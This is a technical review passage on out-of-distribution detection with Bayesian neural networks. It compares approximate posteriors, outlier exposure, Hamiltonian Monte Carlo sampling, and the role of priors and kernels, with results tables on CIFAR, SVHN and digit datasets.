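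On SVHN, three of the four approximations fell below the network trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), and the fourth, SWAG, rose above it. On EMNIST, all four differences had the opposite sign. So an approximation's effect on one pair of datasets does not predict its effect on another.

Most of the SVHN differences are also small relative to the variation expected with three seeds. The variational method loses 2.8 points, about 2.5 times the standard error of that difference, while dropout and Laplace each lose close to one standard error.

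In the two variational rows, using only the mean weights gave an AUC of 83.0 on SVHN, and averaging over the posterior raised it to 83.6. Averaging also added 1.7 points on EMNIST. The loss on SVHN therefore came from the weights that variational training found, not from averaging. Changing the optimizer from SGD to AdamW, another standard training algorithm, lowered the AUC by 4.4 points without any posterior, a larger drop than any of the approximations caused.

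The same problem affects the gains. SWAG centers its Gaussian on an average of many weight settings, which may give a better network than the last setting alone. Dropout also acts during training, where it can improve the features the network learns. Comparing the averaged prediction with a prediction from the same network's central weights would separate the effect of averaging predictions from the effect of a better network, as the variational rows do.

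### Approximate posteriors against training with outliers

With a posterior, the training images are the only data for working out where the network should be uncertain. Outlier exposure also trains the network on examples of unfamiliar images. Kristiadi and colleagues suspected that this extra information, rather than any weakness of Bayesian inference, explained why Bayesian networks did worse at OOD detection.

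They trained wide residual networks and averaged FPR95 over six OOD datasets. All methods share one definition of FPR95, so the figures are comparable with each other but not necessarily with those from other papers. Lower is better:

| Method | CIFAR-10 classifier | CIFAR-100 classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 52.4 | 81.0 |
| Diagonal Laplace, all layers | 53.6 | 81.3 |
| Mean-field variational, last layer | 36.5 | 77.6 |
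| Mean-field variational, all layers (Flipout) | 65.0 | 85.4 |
| Deep ensemble | 32.3 | 73.3 |
| Outlier exposure | 22.8 | 54.0 |

Variational inference did much better than the single network when it covered only the last layer and much worse when it covered all layers. Treating more weights as uncertain therefore doesn't guarantee better detection, although the two versions also differed in how they were trained. The Laplace approximation changed little on CIFAR-10, but it lowered the error rate from 22.4 to 17.1 for a classifier of house numbers.

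Kristiadi and colleagues then added outliers to Bayesian training in four ways. The one that usually worked best gave the network an extra output for "none of these" and trained it to use that output for shrunken ImageNet photographs. For CIFAR-10, this lowered the Laplace network's error rate from 53.6 to 20.1, below that of ordinary outlier exposure, and the deep ensemble's from 32.3 to 17.0.

Smoothed noise made from the training images can replace the photographs. When Kristiadi and colleagues used it, the Laplace network with the extra class had an error rate of 26.4, compared with 31.0 for ordinary outlier exposure on the same noise. This partly answers the objection that suitable outliers may be hard to find, for instance in medical imaging.

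These results support the view that outliers matter more than the choice of posterior, but they do not establish that the posterior helps once outliers are available. The comparison has no single network with the extra class, so the gain over outlier exposure could come from the class alone. One pair of results uses the same training objective, the outlier exposure loss, with and without a Laplace posterior. Adding the posterior barely changed the error rate, which went from 22.8 to 23.3 on CIFAR-10 and from 54.0 to 53.9 on CIFAR-100.

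## What exact posterior inference gains and what it leaves unsolved

If an approximate posterior detects unfamiliar images poorly, the approximation may be bad, or the true posterior may itself be a poor detector. Telling which requires samples from the true posterior. Izmailov and colleagues got close to such samples for image classifiers, using far more computation than any practical system could.

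### The Hamiltonian Monte Carlo experiment

HMC treats the weights as the position of a particle in a landscape whose height is $U(w)=-\log p(\mathcal D\mid w)-\log p(w)$, so the most plausible weights lie in the valleys. For each new sample, the procedure is:

1. Give the particle a random momentum $m$.
2. Follow its motion in many small steps, using the slope of $U$ at each one.
3. Accept the end point with probability $\min\{1,\exp(H_{\text{old}}-H_{\text{new}})\}$, where $H=U(w)+\tfrac12\lVert m\rVert^2$. Otherwise, keep the old weights.

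The last step corrects for errors in the simulated motion. Izmailov and colleagues gave each weight a prior variance of 1/5 and set the length of each path to $\pi/2$ times the prior's standard deviation, or 0.702. With a step size of $10^{-5}$, one sample takes 70,248 simulation steps. Each simulation step uses every training image, so it takes about as much computation as one ordinary training pass.

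They ran three separate chains, discarded the first 50 samples of each and kept the next 240, for a total of 720. Including the discarded samples, this took about 61 million passes through the data. A deep ensemble of 50 networks, their main comparison, took 25,000.

Izmailov and colleagues trained a 20-layer residual network on 40,960 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, which divide evenly among their 512 processors. They did not augment the data with randomly altered copies, because the likelihood of such copies has no clear meaning. They also replaced batch normalization, because it makes the prediction for one training image depend on others. HMC reached an accuracy of 89.6%, compared with 88.5% for the ensemble and 83.4% for a single network. OpenOOD's standard networks reach 95%.

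For detection, they used the maximum of the averaged probabilities and compared it with ODIN and a detector based on the Mahalanobis distance. The AUCs, multiplied by 100, were:

| OOD images | HMC | Deep ensemble | ODIN | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 85.7 | 85.3 | 85.8 | 88.2 |
| SVHN | 88.1 | 85.3 | 96.7 | 99.1 |

On SVHN, HMC misranks 11.9% of pairs, about a fifth fewer than the ensemble's 14.7%. On CIFAR-100, its advantage is only 0.4 points of AUC, about the sampling error of a single AUC with test sets of this size. HMC's higher accuracy could explain much of that gain. If AUC were 23 points higher for correctly classified images than for misclassified ones, as in the ImageNet study described earlier, the 1.1-point difference in accuracy would raise AUC by about 0.3 points.

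The table has no error bars. Fang and colleagues found a standard deviation of 2.5 points between single networks on SVHN, but an average over 50 networks should vary less, so the 2.9-point gain there may well be real.

The table also has no row for a single network or for variational inference, although Izmailov and colleagues trained both for other comparisons. It therefore can't show how much averaging over the posterior improves detection over ordinary training, or how much a mean-field approximation worsens it. Results from other papers don't supply these comparisons. OpenOOD's single networks score 87.2 on CIFAR-100 and 91.5 on SVHN, both higher than HMC, but they have a different design and were trained on all 50,000 images.

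ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector beat HMC by 9 and 11 points on SVHN. Both change the score rather than the posterior, so a better score can matter much more than better inference. The size of their lead is less certain, because the paper's table of settings lists neither method and ODIN averaged only 88.0 on far-OOD data under OpenOOD's tuning rules.

### How far the sampler had converged

The $\hat R$ statistic is a standard check of whether the chains have run long enough. It compares the variance of all chains pooled together with the average variance within each chain, and a value near 1 means the chains cover the same range. $\hat R$ was below 1.1 for about 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 test images, but it was very large for some individual weights, so the chains were sampling different regions of weight space. This matters less for detection, because different weights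 can produce the same predictions.

Izmailov and colleagues also compared one chain's predictions with those of the other two combined, and did the same for cheaper methods against HMC. The distances below are total variation distances:

| Compared with HMC | Same top class, CIFAR-10 | Distance, CIFAR-10 | Same top class, corrupted images | Distance, corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another HMC chain | 94.0% | 0.074 | 86.0% | 0.133 |
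| Deep ensemble | 91.5% | 0.115 | 79.3% | 0.220 |
| Mean-field variational | 88.8% | 0.136 | 75.5% | 0.245 |
| Single network | 85.5% | 0.190 | 72.0% | 0.334 |

Fully converged chains with enough samples would agree almost perfectly. These chains were closer to each other than any method in the table was to them, but the distance between them nearly doubled on corrupted images. The sampler may therefore be less reliable on unusual inputs, the ones that matter for detection. The $\hat R$ check covered CIFAR-10 test images, not CIFAR-100 or SVHN. As Izmailov and colleagues acknowledge, no check can rule out an undiscovered region that contains most of the posterior.

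HMC classified 70.9% of the corrupted images correctly, about the same as a single network (71.0%) and well below the ensemble (77.0%). This tests covariate shift rather than OOD detection, but it shows that a more faithful posterior can give less accurate predictions outside the training distribution.

### Why an exact posterior can be certain about unfamiliar inputs

Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe (2021), in *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?*, argue that Bayes' rule does not guarantee good detection. They imagine a model with two possible functions, $g$ and $h$, which differ at every input. Training data from $g$ soon rule out $h$, and the posterior then has no uncertainty left, even about inputs unlike any in the training set. A posterior detects unfamiliar inputs only if the functions that remain plausible after training agree on familiar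 inputs and disagree elsewhere. Whether they do depends on which functions the prior allowed.

To study this without approximate inference, Henning and colleagues used infinitely wide networks. If the weights are independent random numbers with suitably scaled variances, each output of a wide layer is a sum of many small contributions, so its distribution approaches a Gaussian as the width grows. In the limit, the network becomes a Gaussian process. Its kernel $k$ follows from the activation function, the number of layers and the variances of the weights. With a Gaussian likelihood, the exact posterior variance given earlier for Gaussian processes can be written, at a new input $x_*$, as

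$$\sigma^2(x_*)=k(x_*,x_*)-\sum_i\beta_i(x_*)\,k(x_*,x_i)$$

The first term is the prior variance. The sum is how much the training inputs $x_i$ reduce it, and the coefficients $\beta_i$ depend on the inputs but not on their labels.

The radial basis function (RBF) kernel is $k(x,x')=\exp(-\lVert x-x'\rVert^2/2\ell^2)$, where the length scale $\ell$ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. It is convenient for detection because its prior variance is 1 everywhere and a training input reduces the variance only nearby, so the uncertainty is roughly a constant minus the density of the training inputs.

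The kernel of a ReLU network lacks both properties. For one hidden layer, two inputs, and weight and bias variances of 1, the prior variance is

$$k(x,x)=1.5+\tfrac14\lVert x\rVert^2$$

Even before training, this network's variance is lower near the origin than far from it, and its covariance does not track the distance between inputs. Suppose the training inputs are (2, 2) and (−2, −2) and the noise variance is 0.02. The origin is 2.8 units from both. With an RBF kernel and $\ell=1$, the variance at the origin stays above 0.99, but with the ReLU kernel it drops from 1.5 to 0.36, even though neither training input is nearby.

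Real networks have finite width, so Henning and colleagues also sampled small ones with HMC. D'Angelo and Henning (2021) extend the argument and describe this check in more detail in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*. They used 20 training points from two Gaussian clusters, five HMC chains, and hidden layers with as few as 5 units. Even at moderate widths, the pattern of uncertainty resembled that of the infinite network. They repeated the test as a classification problem, replacing the Gaussian likelihood with a logistic one. Samples of the ReLU network again agreed in places with no training data, so the Gaussian likelihood was not the cause of the agreement.

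If the exact posterior can be a poor detector, a detection benchmark doesn't measure how well a method approximates that posterior. An approximation that needs little compute could even score higher than the exact posterior. D'Angelo and Henning point out that we cannot judge an approximation's quality by its AUC unless we know how the exact posterior performs on the same test.

Their argument applies less directly to the maximum predictive probability, because they measured disagreement between sampled networks, and the maximum probability also depends on the average prediction. If the two training inputs above belonged to opposite classes, the average prediction at the origin would lie exactly on the boundary. The maximum probability there would be 0.5, so the detector would flag the origin despite the low variance. The more serious case for this detector is an unfamiliar input far from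 the boundary for which all the sampled networks give confident predictions.

The advantage of the RBF kernel also did not carry over clearly to images. D'Angelo and Henning trained exact Gaussian processes to separate two handwritten digits, using 1,000 images and a Gaussian likelihood. They then measured how well the disagreement score detected other digits and pictures of clothing from Fashion MNIST:

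| Kernel | AUC, other digits | AUC, clothing |
|---|---|---|
| RBF, $\ell=1$ | 84.9 | 89.3 |
| RBF, $\ell=5$ | 89.2 | 97.9 |
| RBF, $\ell=10$ | 88.4 | 99.0 |
| ReLU network, one hidden layer | 88.4 | 99.5 |

The ReLU kernel was the best of the four on clothing and close to the best on digits. D'Angelo and Henning suggest that ordinary distance between pixel values measures similarity poorly. A short length scale makes some test digits look unfamiliar, and a long one makes some clothing look familiar. So although the theory shows that exact inference can fail, two-dimensional examples do not reliably show which prior will work best on images.

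### Better predictions can mean less uncertainty

D'Angelo and Henning also see a conflict between predicting well and being uncertain about unfamiliar inputs. Their example uses noisy measurements of a sine wave, taken over a limited interval. A modeler who knows the function repeats can choose a periodic kernel. The periodic kernel's mean squared error on held-out data was 0.014, compared with 0.029 for the RBF kernel, although the spread across runs was large. The periodic model also remained confident outside the interval, because its prior implies that the pattern continues there.

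If the function really is periodic, this confidence is justified, because the model can predict the label of an input that it could never have received in training. A detector should still flag that input, even though a good predictor should label it.

The same conflict can arise with images. Li and colleagues note that designers build networks and augment training data to keep predictions the same when an object moves or its appearance changes slightly. If this succeeds, the predictions do little to reveal such changes. A new class, such as a house number, has no correct answer for the network to generalize to, so the sine-wave example does not show that better predictions must harm the detection of new classes.

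### Choosing a prior for the purpose

One reply to Henning and colleagues is to keep Bayesian inference but choose a better prior. Meronen, Trapp and Solin (2021), in *Periodic Activation Functions Induce Stationarity*, replace the ReLU with a periodic function. If each hidden unit computes $\sqrt2\sin(wx+b)$, with $b$ uniform between $-\pi$ and $\pi$, averaging over $b$ gives the kernel

$$k(x,x')=\mathbb E_w\big[\cos\big(w(x-x')\big)\big]$$

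The kernel depends only on the difference between the two inputs, a property called *stationarity*. The prior variance is 1 everywhere. If $w$ has a Gaussian prior with variance $s^2$, the kernel is $\exp(-s^2(x-x')^2/2)$, which is the RBF kernel. Away from the training data, the uncertainty returns to its prior level. Meronen and colleagues illustrated the difference between periodic and standard activations by running HMC on networks with 30 hidden units. They reported that periodic activations performed about as well as standard ones on familiar data.

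Another approach keeps the usual activations and adjusts the weight prior until the network approximates a chosen Gaussian process. *Revisiting the Equivalence of Bayesian Neural Networks and Gaussian Processes* (2024) warns that the approximation may fail far outside the range of inputs used to fit it. To cover unfamiliar inputs, the designer would have to include them in that range, which D'Angelo and Henning compare to training on OOD data. The 2024 paper's remedy is again periodic activations, whose shapes the network learns.

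In a one-dimensional example, D'Angelo and Henning found that models with two different weight priors could both fit the training data well and still give very different uncertainty elsewhere. Izmailov and colleagues sampled networks that classify movie reviews under three families of weight prior. Accuracy stayed between 86.3% and 86.9%, and they conclude that architecture matters more than the weight prior. But they measured accuracy, likelihood and calibration on in-distribution data, so their results don't show how the prior affects uncertainty on out-of-distribution inputs.

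In *Exploring the Uncertainty Properties of Neural Networks' Implicit Priors*, Adlam, Lee and colleagues (2020) give evidence for standard priors. They used the infinite-width version of a convolutional network as a prior for CIFAR-10, kept the softmax likelihood and sampled from the posterior. Mean confidence on SVHN was 0.46, compared with 0.72 for the ordinary trained network. On CIFAR-100 it was 0.47, compared with 0.81. They conclude that ordinary training, which finds one setting of the weights, partly causes overconfidence.

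Adlam and colleagues do not report AUCs, but their accuracies and calibration errors limit what the mean confidence on CIFAR-10 could have been. The infinite network's mean confidence must have been at least 10 points higher on CIFAR-10 than on CIFAR-100, and the ordinary network's at most 5 points higher. This suggests that the infinite network does better on the near test, CIFAR-100, although a difference in means does not determine the AUC. On SVHN, either network could have the larger gap. Both were weak classifiers, with accuracies of 61% and 58%.

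More recent evidence that the prior matters comes from tabular data rather than images. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) added random functions with a chosen length scale to the members of an ensemble. Across eight datasets, the mean AUC for detection was 84.4, compared with 74.9 when the random functions came from ordinary networks and 73.4 for an ensemble whose members trained on different resamples of the data. Among these priors, a length scale of 0.25 gave the best detection, but 0.5 gave uncertainties that better matched the size of the prediction errors. Because these were ensembles, the result supports the argument about priors but does not test exact inference.

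### More data and more disagreement

Another objection, from Li and colleagues, is that the posterior narrows as training data accumulate. With unlimited data it may leave no uncertainty about the weights, and it would then no longer help to detect unfamiliar images, even though such images would still exist. To illustrate this, they fitted a last-layer Laplace approximation to features from an ImageNet network, using three classes (airplane, dog and truck). With more training images, detection by the maximum probability got worse and approached that of a single setting of the weights.

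D'Angelo and Henning note that in some models, disagreement outside the training distribution may persist even with unlimited data, because those data need not determine the function there. Li and colleagues kept the features fixed and left only the last layer uncertain, so models sampled from the posterior can disagree only a little once there are enough training examples.

Results from Raina and Schmah support only part of the objection. For their small networks trained on handwritten digits, the average AUCs of the entropy score were:

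| Training images | Single network | Mean-field posterior | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 46.8 | 85.8 | 39.0 |
| 1,000 | 73.3 | 91.8 | 18.5 |
| 5,000 | 79.4 | 95.6 | 16.3 |

The posterior's advantage shrank as the training set grew, as Li and colleagues would expect. But its AUC rose, perhaps because the networks also learned better features from the extra images.

Measuring disagreement alone, as D'Angelo and Henning recommend, has not reliably improved detection, as the weak results for mutual information showed. In *Logit Disagreement*, Raina (2025) proposes comparing logits instead. Let $z_m$ be the logit that sampled network $m$ gives to the predicted class, with negative values replaced by a tiny positive number. The score is

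$$D(x)=\frac{1}{\sum_m\eta_m^2},\qquad \eta_m=\frac{z_m}{\sum_j z_j}$$

If two networks give logits of 8 and 8, the score is 2, but if they give 15 and 1, it is 1.13. A low score flags the image as out-of-distribution. This score and two similar ones often did better than mutual information, but only as well as entropy. For CIFAR-10, Raina also multiplied the standard deviations of the last layer's weights by 100 before making predictions, to make the sampled networks vary more. The CIFAR-10 results therefore describe this widened posterior, not the one that training produced.

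With faster sampling, researchers could test these ideas on a closer approximation to the true posterior. *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles* (2025) starts its sampler from the members of a deep ensemble, and the sampler runs much faster than an established variant of HMC. Large datasets remain a limitation, and the paper did not try alternative priors.
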